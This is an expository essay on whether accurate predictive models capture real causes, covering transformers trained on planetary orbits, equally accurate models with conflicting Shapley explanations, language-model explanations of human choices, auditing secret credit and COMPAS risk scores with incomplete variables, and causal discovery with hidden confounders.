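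Suppose the government reassigns everyone's savings by lottery. In the first world, savings no longer carry any information about income, so the bank should predict average repayment for everyone. In the second, it should keep using 0.8B. A predictor with low regret must react differently in the two worlds, so its reaction reveals which world it is in. The bank's fixed model keeps predicting 0.8B in both, and its mean squared error in the first world, excluding unpredictable noise in repayment, rises from 0.36 to 1.64. Predicting the average for everyone would give an error of 1.

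Developers usually measure accuracy on held-out cases from the same source as the training data. This involves one distribution and no shifts, so even very high accuracy doesn't meet the first condition. The theorem is also about what an observer could reconstruct from the agent's decisions, so it doesn't guarantee that anyone will find a readable causal graph inside the model. It does suggest that there would be good reason to think a model had captured the causes if it kept predicting well after many different interventions, given only a description of each intervention.

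### A transformer trained on planetary orbits

Planetary motion is a good test case because its explanation is already known. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the masses of the sun and the planet and the distance between them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a neural network trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's force law.

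Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and turned each into a sequence of positions. They then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. Its predictions for solar systems outside its training data had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

Vafa and colleagues tested what the network had learned by training it on new tasks. Under Newton's laws, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine their later motion. If the network had organised its knowledge around these variables, it should have been quick to learn other quantities that depend on them. They made 100 small datasets, each with 100 examples labelled by a simple function of these variables, and trained a separate copy of the network on each. They then compared the copies' predictions for other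 orbits. The copies often made similar predictions for orbits that differed greatly in these variables, and different predictions for orbits that were nearly the same.

The researchers also trained the network to predict the force on each planet. Given 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on a larger set of solar systems and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When they repeated this with a model that received Newton's variables directly, the search found the correct law every time. The task was therefore possible, and the transformer failed because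 of what it had learned about orbits.

Experiments with the board game Othello suggest what such networks learn instead. Different Othello boards can allow the same set of legal moves. Vafa and colleagues trained networks that already predicted moves well to reconstruct the board. The reconstructions were often wrong but frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real board. The networks had learned enough about the board to predict legal moves, which was all their original training had rewarded.

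*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the orbit result to the way Vafa and colleagues had encoded positions. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. Without accurate positions, it couldn't work out the distances it needed to work out gravity. Liu and colleagues instead supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to teach the network to recover from small errors.

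They then varied how many past positions the network could use. To see what it was calculating, they tested whether a weighted sum of its internal activity matched the force on the planet or the measurements of its ellipse:

| Past positions available | Match with force (R²) | Match with ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network's activity matched Newton's account when it was given a short history and Kepler's when it was given a long one. The networks with longer histories also predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. This counts against the idea that pressure to predict leads to the mechanism, since the networks that predicted better matched Kepler's account rather than Newton's.

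The experiment shows that a transformer can learn something like Newton's account, but the researchers gave it a lot of help. They chose a history of two positions because they knew that Newton's laws need no more. All their suns had the same mass, so two positions were enough to determine the next one, and a network could hardly predict it accurately without computing something equivalent to the force. In the data of Vafa and colleagues, the suns had different masses, so two positions would not have been enough. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that their test works only if researchers already know which quantity to look for, but someone studying an unfamiliar phenomenon would not know this.

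If a passing star knocked a planet off course, the force law would still give the right path, but the old ellipse would not. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a Newtonian network would predict accurately in situations unlike its training data. The theorem by Richens and Everitt requires this kind of shift, and simulations of undisturbed orbits contain none.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

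McCormick (2026), in *Position*, argues that the same problem is common wherever modern machine learning does well. When measurements are numerous and indirect, many incompatible mechanisms imply almost the same relationships within the range of the data, so an accurate prediction is weak evidence for any one of them, even if it comes with a coherent explanation. Statisticians call the existence of many equally accurate models the *Rashomon effect*, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

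Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, demonstrates the effect with 10,000 invented credit scores, calculated from this formula:

score = 850 + 2.5 × history − 15 × inquiries − 4 × delinquencies − 100 × utilization

The four features are independent. For a linear formula, the average size of a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times its average distance from its mean. Inquiries, for example, are spread evenly from 0 to 10, so the answer is 15 × 2.5 = 37.5. Li trained several kinds of model on the scores, all with low error, and computed Shapley values for each:

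| Feature | True formula | Random forest | Support vector machine | Multi-layer perceptron | Convolutional network | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiries | 37.5 | 35.8 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 37.8 | 41.8 |
| History | 31.25 | 29.6 | 27.7 | 30.5 | 35.4 | 31.4 |
| Utilization | 25 | 24 | 22.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 | 23.7 |
| Delinquencies | 24 | 22.4 | 22.9 | 23.4 | 25.4 | 22.1 |

Every model ranks inquiries first and history second, but the support vector machine and the convolutional network put the other two features in the wrong order. This disagreement is small because the true values of those two features are almost equal. Correlated features can produce much larger disagreements. In the earlier example with two features that always have the same value, f = x1 and f = x2 are equally accurate, but their explanations attribute the output entirely to different features. We could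 not find out which explanation is right about the world by collecting more data of the same kind.

Li also proves that a small change in the population can expose a wrong explanation. Suppose we use an explanation to make predictions, and over the whole population its average error differs from that of the true model by at most ε. Suppose also that there is some group of cases for which the explanation's average error is at least δ higher. Now change the population so that a fraction λ of cases comes from that group and the rest are as before. The new cases add at least λδ to the explanation's disadvantage, and the old ones can offset at most ε of this. The explanation therefore does worse than the true model by at least

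λδ − ε

If δ is 0.5 and ε is 0.01, moving a tenth of the population into the group gives a disadvantage of at least 0.04. For the bank, the group might be people who have inherited large savings but earn little. As long as few of them apply, the bank loses almost nothing by assuming that savings lead to repayment. It loses much more if it starts advertising to heirs.

Li's remedy is to collect many explanations that do about equally well and combine them. Language models write the explanations, use them to make predictions and revise them based on the errors. Li reports that this improved accuracy in predicting which customers would leave, how long patients would survive and which items people would click on. But explanations that improve prediction can still be wrong about causes. Combining explanations can also hide a real difference. With the two equal features, averaging the Shapley values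 for f = x1 and f = x2 gives each feature 1/4 of a point, the same as the conditional Shapley values did. That average is a fair summary of what we can learn from the data, but it is wrong about both models, and also about the world if only one of the features is a cause.

Looking for what all the accurate models have in common may be more useful. Sullivan recommends comparing models as one way to reduce link uncertainty, and a finding that holds across very different models is less likely to be an artifact of one of them. But models fitted to the same records can share a mistake. Any accurate model of the bank's original records will give higher scores to people with more savings, because savings are the only input. Comparing these models therefore cannot reveal that income is missing.

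### Predicting and explaining human choices

Language models make it especially easy to mistake a prediction for an explanation, because they can supply both in fluent prose. Researchers now use them to predict what people will choose and to give reasons for those choices. In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) distinguishes between predicting a decision, writing a plausible rationale for it, and explaining it, which requires correctly identifying something that produced or shaped the decision. Wang argues that the usual evidence supports only the first two.

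Wang's main example is a study of choices between gambles. A language model might correctly predict that a woman will refuse a coin toss to win or lose $100, and attribute this to *loss aversion*, meaning that losses bother her more than equal gains please her. That may be true, but she might instead value each extra dollar a little less than the one before, which would make her dislike risk even when she couldn't lose money. She would refuse in both cases, so the correct prediction doesn't favour either explanation.

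A researcher could tell the two causes apart by offering her a choice between a certain $100 and a coin toss for $200 or nothing. Neither option can lose her money. If only losses bother her, she has no reason to prefer the certain $100, but if each extra dollar matters less to her than the last, she will still prefer it. Wang recommends tests like this, in which the researcher first decides which cause the explanation is supposed to identify and then changes something that would matter only if that cause were at work.

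The tests should also rule out a simpler way to get the same result, in which one system predicts the choice by any method and a second system writes a psychological-sounding reason for it. If the second system's reasons are just as convincing, then a convincing reason is no evidence that the cause has been found. Researchers have recently trained a language model to write out its reasoning before predicting a choice, and rewarded it for correct predictions. Wang considers this stronger evidence than a rationale added afterwards, because the reasoning may contribute to the prediction. But even if the reasoning accurately described how the model arrived at its prediction, it would explain Ŷ, the predicted choice. Whether it also explains Y, the woman's actual choice, depends on what went on in her mind.

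One could object that people are no better at this. In an experiment that Wang cites, researchers secretly switched the outcomes of people's choices, and many gave convincing reasons for choices they had never made. Wang answers that psychologists already treat such reports as data to check against other evidence, and should treat a language model's account the same way. If an account passed the right tests, it would deserve credit for what those tests covered. In the gambling example, the tests would cover choices driven by loss aversion, in that kind of gamble and among people like those tested.

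## When nobody outside knows which variables the model uses

The developers of a fitted model can list all its inputs, unlike the influences on a woman's choice between gambles, which nobody can list in full. But outsiders often don't know a model's inputs. A lender may keep them secret, so a journalist or regulator has to explain the scores with whatever records she can get. Predictions are causally self-contained when the explanation covers all the inputs, but if it uses a different set of variables, hidden confounding can return even though the model hasn't changed.

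### Credit cards as a stand-in for income

In the loan example, income A affects savings, B = 0.8A + U_B, and the bank's model is Ŷ = 0.8B. Let C be the number of credit cards a person has, again measured from the average and scaled to have a variance of 1:

C = 0.6A + U_C, where U_C has variance 0.64

An auditor has only each applicant's number of cards and score. In terms of income, the score is Ŷ = 0.64A + 0.8U_B, so the covariance of cards and score is 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.384. Dividing by the variance of C, which is 1, gives a slope of 0.384, so people with more cards get higher scores on average.

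If someone mailed an extra card to randomly chosen applicants, their scores would stay the same, because cards don't affect savings or anything else the model uses. The full graph is C ← A → B → Ŷ, which is Markovian. The auditor sees only C and Ŷ, and leaving out A and B turns the graph into C ↔ Ŷ, which is semi-Markovian.

Suppose she now obtains everyone's income. Income accounts for all of the score except 0.8U_B, which is unrelated to cards, so a regression of the score on both variables gives income a coefficient of 0.64 and cards a coefficient of 0. The graph over the three variables is C ← A → Ŷ, with no bidirected edge, even though it still omits savings, the model's only input.

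A missing input doesn't always cause confounding. A bidirected edge appears between a recorded variable and Ŷ when an unrecorded cause affects both through paths that contain no other recorded variable. A missing input that is unrelated to all of the auditor's recorded variables only adds noise. One that is an effect of a recorded variable, as a prescription is of a disease, only carries part of that variable's effect on Ŷ.

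Recording the common cause inaccurately has part of the same effect as leaving it out. If people misreport their incomes with independent errors of variance 0.36, the coefficient on cards is 0.138 instead of 0. About a third of the original slope remains, and an auditor who thought she had controlled for income would attribute it to the cards.

### What the auditor's list may contain

Her list might include all the inputs, only some of them, or only proxies for them. The example for the second row of this table is the bank that uses Ŷ = 0.6B + 0.2 × age. Age and savings have a correlation of 0.5 because older people have had longer to save.

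| What the auditor records | Slope in the records | Effect of changing it | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings, the only input | 0.8 | 0.8 | B → Ŷ |
| Savings, when the bank also uses age | 0.7 | 0.6 | B → Ŷ and B ↔ Ŷ |
| Credit cards, a proxy | 0.384 | 0 | C ↔ Ŷ |

In the second row, the extra 0.1 is the coefficient on age times the correlation, 0.2 × 0.5. The auditor is right that savings matter but overstates how much. In the third row, she wrongly concludes that cards matter. But a variable that isn't an input can still affect the score. If she had recorded income alone, the slope and the effect would both have been 0.64, because income affects savings and nothing confounds the relationship between income and the score.

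High-level features are a different case because the inputs, such as pixels, may be known. Sani and colleagues assume that a fairly simple function of some high-level features approximates the output, and that people have labelled only some of those features. Suppose a bird classifier also responds to the background, which nobody has labelled. A bird's species affects both the shape of its wings and where people photograph it, so wing shape and the output have a hidden common cause. Labelling the backgrounds would help the auditor in a way that storing every pixel wouldn't.

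### Reasons to assume self-containment anyway

One argument is that a model's inputs determine its output even when they are secret, so given those inputs there is no confounding. Chen and Bhatia rely on this when they exclude hidden confounders of a feature and the prediction from their predictive graphs. They designed the method for black boxes, but they treat only how the model works as unknown and assume that the list of features includes everything the model takes in.

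That assumption matters a lot for the auditor. If her list contains only credit cards, the method labels cards a direct cause of the score. The theorem behind the method is correct, but it requires a complete list, and hers is incomplete even though a complete one exists somewhere in the bank.

An auditor with query access can submit forms to the model and choose the savings entry at random, so that it has no cause in common with the applicant's age, income or anything else. She can then measure the effect of savings on the model's output even if she doesn't know all the inputs. Suppose the bank's software reads savings from the form and looks up age in another database. Past records give her a slope of 0.7 for savings, but randomizing the savings field gives the correct slope, 0.6.

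Many auditors have only the records, in which savings weren't randomly assigned. Even an auditor who can query the model can't set an input she doesn't know about. If the software looked up each applicant's age, for example, she couldn't explain why two identical forms got different scores, because she wouldn't know that the ages differed. If the model also gave savings more weight for older applicants, her estimate of the effect of savings on the score would be an average over the ages of the people whose forms she used, and it might not hold for a younger group.

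Lenders can use only what they collect, so an auditor with two hundred columns of applicant data may well have every input the model uses. A fixed model with no randomness always gives the same score for the same inputs, so if two applicants match in every column but have different scores, either an input is missing from her list or the records contain a mistake. Finding no such pair doesn't prove that the list is complete.

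Passing this test doesn't prove that the list is complete. In the earlier example with two equal features, an auditor who had recorded only x2 could predict every score perfectly, even though the model ignores x2.

A longer list also needs far more data. Chen and Bhatia point out that 100 yes-or-no features have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, so seeing each one even once would take at least that many cases. Their faster methods avoid this by making further assumptions about the data. These methods were 85% to 97% accurate in simulations with 100 variables, 100,000 cases, and seven to ten direct causes of the prediction. But the true causes were always on the list, and when a method returned too many candidates, the researchers cut the result down to the correct number. This is good evidence that a search can work when the list is complete, but someone auditing a secret model can't be sure that it is.

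### How much the records can establish alone

Suppose the auditor makes no assumptions about what is missing. Let x mean that an applicant has several credit cards, x′ that they don't, and ŷ that the model approves them. She wants P(ŷ | do(x)), the share of all applicants whom the model would approve if everyone had several cards. She can work out limits for it as follows:

1. Some applicants already have several cards. The intervention changes nothing for them, so the records show what would happen. Those among them whom the model approves make up a share P(x, ŷ) of all applicants.
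2. The rest, a share P(x′), don't have several cards, and the records don't show how the model would treat them if they did. It might approve none of them or all of them.

Adding the two groups gives

P(x, ŷ) ≤ P(ŷ | do(x)) ≤ P(x, ŷ) + P(x′)

If half the applicants have several cards and the model approves 70% of those, then P(x, ŷ) = 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The answer is between 0.35 and 0.35 + 0.5 = 0.85. If the predictions were self-contained given cards, it would be exactly 0.7. The gap between the limits is always P(x′), the share of applicants without several cards, so the records narrow the answer much only if nearly everyone already has several cards.

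The effect of having several cards is even harder to determine, because it requires a comparison with P(ŷ | do(x′)). If the model approves 40% of those without several cards, that probability is between 0.2 and 0.7 by the same reasoning. The effect could then range from 0.35 − 0.7 = −0.35 to 0.85 − 0.2 = 0.65. Whatever the approval rates are, this range has a width of 1 and includes zero. Without further assumptions, we can't tell from the records whether extra cards raise the chance of approval, lower it or have no effect.

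More applicants of the same kind would make the approval rates more precise but would not narrow the range. Adding columns doesn't narrow it by itself either. For example, if the auditor works out the limits separately for each age group and averages them, she gets the same limits. Recording income helped in the linear example only because we knew that nothing else confounded cards with the score.

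*Causal computations in Semi Markovian Structural Causal Models using divide and conquer* (Bjøru, Cabañas and colleagues, 2025) describes a general way to find such limits. The method considers every causal model that fits both the graph and the data, and reports the smallest and largest answers that any of these models gives. In the card example, an applicant might be approved however many cards they have, refused however many they have, approved only with several cards, or approved only without them. Applicants of each type may or may not have several cards, which makes eight kinds of applicant. The records give only the share of applicants in each of the four combinations of cards and decision, so many mixtures of the eight kinds fit them.

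Some questions can only be answered with a range, even without hidden confounding. In one example, 53.8% of untreated patients survive and 67.7% of treated ones do, so the average effect of treatment is 13.9 percentage points. But the share of patients who would survive only if treated could be anywhere from 13.9% to 46.2%, because the treatment might also kill some patients who would have lived without it. An auditor who asks whether a particular applicant's cards made the difference faces this uncertainty as well as the confounding.

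Bjøru and colleagues extend their method to combine ordinary records with experiments. Querying a predictive model is an experiment. An auditor who could submit forms with a randomly chosen number of cards would find that the number did not affect the model's prediction.

### The dispute over COMPAS

Much of the argument about COMPAS, the criminal risk score that Watson audited, has been about inputs that outsiders cannot see. Its maker, Northpointe (now equivant), collects answers to 137 questions from defendants and their criminal records. Race is not one of the questions, according to the news organisation ProPublica.

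In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) describe ProPublica's analysis of records from Broward County, Florida. They fitted a logistic regression to 6,172 defendants to predict who got a medium or high score rather than a low one. The regression included race, sex, three age bands, the number of prior offences, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person was charged with a new crime within two years. The coefficient for Black defendants was 0.477.

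The regression's baseline case is a white man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offences and doesn't reoffend. His fitted probability of getting a medium or high score is about 18%. For a Black man who is otherwise the same, it is about 26%, which is 45% higher. The corresponding increase for the separate violence score was 77%. ProPublica's main article said the test had "isolated the effect of race" from criminal history, reoffending, age and sex.

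Since race wasn't an input, its coefficient must reflect something else that affected the scores. For example, discrimination by employers might have changed defendants' answers about work, so that race affected the scores through an input missing from the regression. Or race and some of the answers might have a common cause, such as the neighbourhood where a person grew up. The regression can't distinguish between these explanations. It also controls for later offences, which COMPAS could not have used because they hadn't happened yet. That makes sense for checking whether people with similar later offences had received similar scores, but less sense for finding out what the software responds to.

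Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, object that nobody outside the company had the data for such a claim. COMPAS groups questionnaire items into subscales and combines these with two ages, the defendant's current age and age at first arrest. Even after adding probation records to ProPublica's data, they had only some of the items:

| Subscale | Items available | Used in |
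|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | 4 of 4 | General score |
| History of noncompliance | 3 of 5 | Violence score |
| History of violence | 8 of 9 | Violence score |
| Vocation and education | 0 of 12 | Both |
| Substance abuse | 0 of 10 | General score |

Rudin and colleagues make the same objection to two other attempts to reconstruct COMPAS from ProPublica's data. If age is correlated with the missing answers, a model fitted without them will use age in their place and so misrepresent how COMPAS uses age. The bank's auditor made this mistake when she found a slope of 0.7 for savings.

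They tried to compensate for the missing answers using what the company had published about the formula. According to the company's guide, only the two ages can lower a score. Someone with no criminal history, whose first arrest is the current one, should therefore have the lowest possible score for their age, provided the unseen subscales add nothing. The lowest scores at each age should then show the effect of age alone, even if the missing answers are correlated with age in the whole population.

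The guide's formula gives age a constant weight, so the lowest scores at each age should have formed a straight line. Instead, they fell faster at younger ages. For the general score, the minimum fell by 0.056 points a year up to about age 33, by 0.033 up to about 50, and by 0.021 after that. For the violence score, it fell by 0.205 points a year up to about age 22 and by 0.026 after about 48.

This is a clever way to learn about a secret model, but it depends on an assumption that could not be checked because the data included none of the items on work and education. If almost all 18-year-olds get some risk points for having no steady job or qualifications, the lowest score at 18 includes those points, and age will look more important among the young than it is. A formula with a constant weight for age could then produce a curve like the one observed.

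If the curve is right, it undermines ProPublica's regression. The formula Rudin and colleagues fitted gives an 18-year-old a violence score about 0.8 points higher than a 22-year-old's based on age alone, but ProPublica put both in the same age band. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger than white ones, so some of the effect of age within each band could show up as an effect of race, just as cards kept part of their coefficient when people misreported their incomes. Rudin and colleagues wrote in their 2018 preprint that ProPublica assumed a linear effect of age, and they corrected this to three bands in the published article.

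Rudin and colleagues also tested more directly whether COMPAS scores depend on race. They subtracted their estimate of the age effect from each score and trained four kinds of model to predict the remainder, with and without race as an input. For the general score, the linear model's typical error (root mean square error) was 0.573 without race and 0.562 with it. The gains for the other models were similarly small. The researchers concluded that, after accounting for age and criminal history, COMPAS depends at most weakly on race.

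But a small gain in accuracy can accompany a noticeable difference in scores. Suppose half the defendants belong to a group that scores d points higher, and membership is unrelated to the other variables. Ignoring the group then raises the mean squared error by d²/4. The difference between 0.573² and 0.562² is about 0.0125, which makes d about 0.22. About half the defendants in ProPublica's sample were Black, so this is a usable rough guide. By Rudin and colleagues' formula, 0.22 points is the effect of about four years of age for a young adult. This doesn't show that race caused the gap, but "at most weak" may understate its size.

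For every model they built that used race, they found another that was almost as accurate without it, so an accurate imitation of COMPAS that uses race doesn't show that COMPAS does. But an accurate imitation without race doesn't show that race is irrelevant either, since the missing answers about work and education might be closely related to race.

### Northpointe's replies

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied to Rudin and colleagues on behalf of the company. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes their reply that the guide contains a "clearly informal description" and that explaining variable transformations was beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues take this as a sign that COMPAS transforms age, as they had conjectured. That seems a fair reading, although the company didn't say what the transformation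 was.

Jackson and Mendoza also said that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. When Rudin and colleagues redid the analysis with arrests, they found a somewhat clearer relationship between criminal history and the general score. They had earlier found the dependence on criminal history surprisingly weak and had suggested that COMPAS might rely on less suitable information instead. Part of that weakness may have come from counting charges, since an outsider's variable can have the same name as the model's input but measure something different.

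The two sides disagree even about the number of inputs. Critics often say 137, the number of items on the questionnaire. Equivant's 2018 *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a different critical article, says that the risk assessment has six inputs and that most of the 137 items serve to assess defendants' needs. Rudin and colleagues count up to 26 questionnaire items behind the violence score. Some of this disagreement may be about what counts as an input. The formula in the guide has only five terms, but three of them are subscales that each combine several answers, so counting the subscales as inputs gives a much shorter list than counting the answers.

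The company also said that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to the risk variables and the scoring process. If so, a county's own analysts could give a self-contained explanation of a score even though a defendant could not. Rudin and colleagues reply that defendants in Wisconsin were told only that the calculation was proprietary.

Rudin and colleagues describe the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who was denied parole and later found a mistake on his COMPAS form. He couldn't show that the mistake had changed his score because he didn't know how the software used that input. Other errors may be harder to notice. One person in the Florida records had 22 arrests and 40 charges, including armed robbery, but received the lowest possible violence score. Rudin and colleagues suspect a mistake in the data but can't confirm it without the formula.

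Some of ProPublica's figures compare Ŷ with recorded reoffending, so anyone can calculate them without knowing how COMPAS works. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, ProPublica found that 45% of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received a low score.

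Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, argue that ProPublica used faulty statistics and failed to show racial bias. Rudin and colleagues report that a simple model using only age would be as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. Their result weakens any inference from the error rates that COMPAS secretly uses race, but people who did not reoffend still had different chances of a high score depending on their race.

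### Estimating explanations without the model

An auditor who can't run a model might hope that experience with other models would help. *ExplainerPFN* tests this idea for someone who knows the input columns and has the predictions. The researchers trained a neural network to guess Shapley values as follows:

1. They generated an artificial dataset from a random causal graph.
2. They trained a small model to predict one variable from some of the others.
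3. They computed that model's Shapley values, which they could do because they had the model.
4. They trained the network to estimate those values from the inputs and predictions alone.

They repeated this with hundreds of thousands of artificial datasets, then tried the tool on 11 real ones. When the model being explained was a random forest, the correlation between the tool's estimates and the forest's actual Shapley values ranged from 0.10, for data on national flags, to 0.90, for data on banknotes, with a median of 0.44. In a separate test on public health insurance in Alabama, with age, education, income and sex as inputs, the correlation was 0.32. The tool agreed well with the actual values for education and income but exaggerated the contribution of age.

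These results show that a tool can learn to extract some information about a model's Shapley values from its inputs and predictions, without querying the model. The researchers also gave another tool ten of the forest's actual explanations for each dataset, and it did better than ExplainerPFN on seven of the 11. An auditor who can persuade a company to release even ten explanations may therefore learn more than she could from the predictions alone.

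Improving the tool cannot remove all of the error, because models that make the same predictions can have different Shapley values, as with the two equal features. The tool can only give the answer most typical of the models it was trained on. The researchers accept this, but their tests compare the estimates with the Shapley values of particular models, so a low correlation could mean either that the tool performed badly or that the data were compatible with several answers.

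The tests also don't show what happens when the model uses inputs that the tool doesn't receive. The researchers removed some variables from the artificial worlds' data, but they did so before training the model, so the model never used them. In the real datasets, too, the tool received every column that the model used.

The tool's last step suggests it would do badly. Shapley values have to add up to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction. If the tool's estimates don't add up to that difference, it divides the shortfall equally among the columns it has. If an auditor had only columns for credit cards and car ownership, the tool would attribute each bank score's entire difference from the average to those two, although neither affects the score.

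The researchers recommend the tool for deciding what to investigate further, and warn that companies could misuse its estimates as evidence of fairness. Applied to ProPublica's records, the tool would have to divide each COMPAS score among the recorded columns, such as age, sex and prior offences, and would attribute nothing to the 22 answers about work, education and drugs that Rudin and colleagues never saw.

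## Finding the causes of a prediction when confounders are hidden

An auditor rarely knows whether her list of features is complete, so Sani and colleagues assume that it isn't. They explain an image classifier by high-level features, such as the shape of a bird's wing, and allow for hidden variables that affect both a feature and the output, Ŷ. To use their method, an auditor needs only labelled images and the classifier's predictions for them, not query access.

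### From labelled images to a causal graph

The method has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on pixels in the usual way, or take one that someone else has trained, and record Ŷ for each image.
2. Collect labels for the high-level features in the same images, usually from people who have looked at them.
3. Run an algorithm called Fast Causal Inference (FCI) on the features and Ŷ, leaving out the pixels. Tell it in advance that Ŷ causes none of the features.
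4. Read the edge between each feature and Ŷ in the resulting graph.

FCI starts with an edge between every pair of variables. It deletes an edge if the two variables are independent, either across all cases or among cases with the same values of some other variables. It then uses the pattern of deletions to infer what it can about the direction of the remaining edges. The result is a *partial ancestral graph*, which shows what all the causal graphs that fit these independencies have in common. A small circle at the end of an edge means the data don't determine whether that end is an arrowhead or a tail.

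| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Feature → Ŷ | The feature affects the prediction, perhaps through other variables |
| Feature ↔ Ŷ | The feature doesn't affect the prediction, but a hidden variable affects both |
| Feature ∘→ Ŷ | The feature affects the prediction, or a hidden variable affects both, or both are true |
| No edge | The two are independent once some set of the other recorded features is known (possibly none) |

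### How independence can reveal a hidden cause

Two variables are not enough to reveal a hidden cause. If the bank's auditor records only credit cards and scores, FCI draws ∘→, which doesn't settle whether a hidden variable affects both. But suppose a card company mailed offers to people chosen at random, and those people ended up with more cards. If cards raised scores, people who got an offer would have higher scores on average. If their scores are no higher, cards don't affect the score. Since the score doesn't affect cards either, some hidden variable, in this case income, must affect both.

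Among people with the same number of cards, those who got no offer tend to have higher incomes, because something other than an offer has to account for their cards. They therefore tend to have higher scores. So the offer is related to the score among people with the same number of cards, even though it is unrelated to the score overall. When FCI finds this pattern, it draws a bidirected edge between cards and score.

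Other patterns rule out a hidden common cause. Suppose the auditor records income, lottery winnings and savings, and the score depends on savings and on some inputs unrelated to all three. Income and lottery winnings are unrelated to each other, but both raise savings. Among people with equal savings, neither income nor lottery winnings is related to the score. If a hidden variable raised both savings and scores, then among people with equal savings, those with lower incomes would tend to have more of that variable and therefore higher scores. Their scores are not higher, so FCI draws an ordinary arrow from savings to the score.

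*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) points out that a method can detect evidence of confounding without identifying the confounders. The auditor would learn from a bidirected edge that something affects both cards and scores, but she would have to work out for herself that it was income.

### Shapes with one cause left out

Sani and colleagues first tried the method on 5,000 simulated black-and-white images containing horizontal bars, vertical bars, circles and rectangles. Vertical bars and circles made the outcome Y = 1 more likely. Rectangles had no effect on Y, but they were correlated with it because circles and horizontal bars made rectangles more likely. A neural network trained on the pixels predicted Y correctly for 81% of another 2,000 images.

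They then ran FCI without the labels for circles, as if nobody had collected them. FCI correctly drew a bidirected edge between rectangles and Ŷ, and marked vertical bars as a possible cause. But they knew which shapes were causes only because they had generated Y themselves. The network might have learned to use rectangles as a clue, and then the "correct" graph would have been wrong about Ŷ.

A 2023 version of the paper fixes this. Sani and colleagues trained a network to detect each shape and then fitted a logistic regression to its detections. The coefficients confirmed that the final prediction, which was correct for 77.89% of 20,000 images, depended only on vertical and horizontal bars. In this version, circles and horizontal bars made triangles more likely, and the researchers left out the labels for horizontal bars. FCI drew a bidirected edge between triangles and Ŷ and again marked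 vertical bars as a possible cause of Ŷ.

Circles play the same role here as the card offers. Under the simulation's equations, about 42% of images have a horizontal bar, whether or not they have a circle. Among images with a triangle, 77% of those without a circle have a horizontal bar, compared with 64% of those with one. So circles are unrelated to Ŷ overall but related to it among images with triangles. The simulation is good evidence that the method can tell a cause from a correlated feature when the shapes are clear and the data are plentiful, but it is only one simulation.

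### Birds and chest X-rays

To test the method on real images, Sani and colleagues trained a network to sort 3,538 photographs of birds into nine groups, such as gulls, sparrows and woodpeckers. It classified 86.57% of the test images correctly. The researchers combined the 312 yes-or-no labels that came with the photographs into 26 features. They then ran FCI on 50 resampled versions of the data and counted how often it identified each feature as a cause or possible cause of the network's predictions. It identified wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape most often.

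They used the same procedure for a network that detects pneumonia. The data were 120 chest X-rays with pneumonia and 119 without, and the network was 74.55% accurate on images held out for testing. The features were seven findings from radiologists' reports. The possible causes that were most stable over 100 resampled datasets were atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), infiltration, and effusion (a build-up of fluid), all clinically relevant to pneumonia. Findings such as nodules seemed to matter less.

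These results are weaker than they look. The counts combine → with ∘→, and a ∘→ edge is compatible with the feature having no effect. The bird result also changed between versions of the paper. FCI has a threshold for how strong the evidence of a relationship must be to keep an edge, and this was 0.05 in the first version and 0.00001 in the 2023 version. In the 2023 version, the most stable features became size, eye colour and bill shape, although other passages still name wing shape and wing pattern. The images and the network's reported accuracy were the same, so an auditor could get a different explanation of the same classifier by changing a setting.

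The data also make it hard to separate Ŷ from Y. The network had trained on most of the bird photographs in the analysis, and its predictions for those may reproduce the labels it had learned. In the X-ray data, the images without pneumonia came from patients whose reports listed no findings, so every finding appears only in pneumonia images. A network could detect pneumonia by some other sign, or by a difference between X-ray machines, and its output would still correlate with the findings.

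Sani and colleagues compared their graphs with two popular methods on the same networks. LIME fits a simple model to a classifier's behaviour around one image and highlights the regions that matter, while SHAP gives Shapley values to pixels. Both methods highlighted the bird's body or large parts of the lung. This doesn't tell a user whether the classifier responded to a wing's shape or its pattern, since the two are in the same place. The comparison used a few example images, so it shows that pixel maps provide different information from the graphs, not that the maps were wrong about the pixels.

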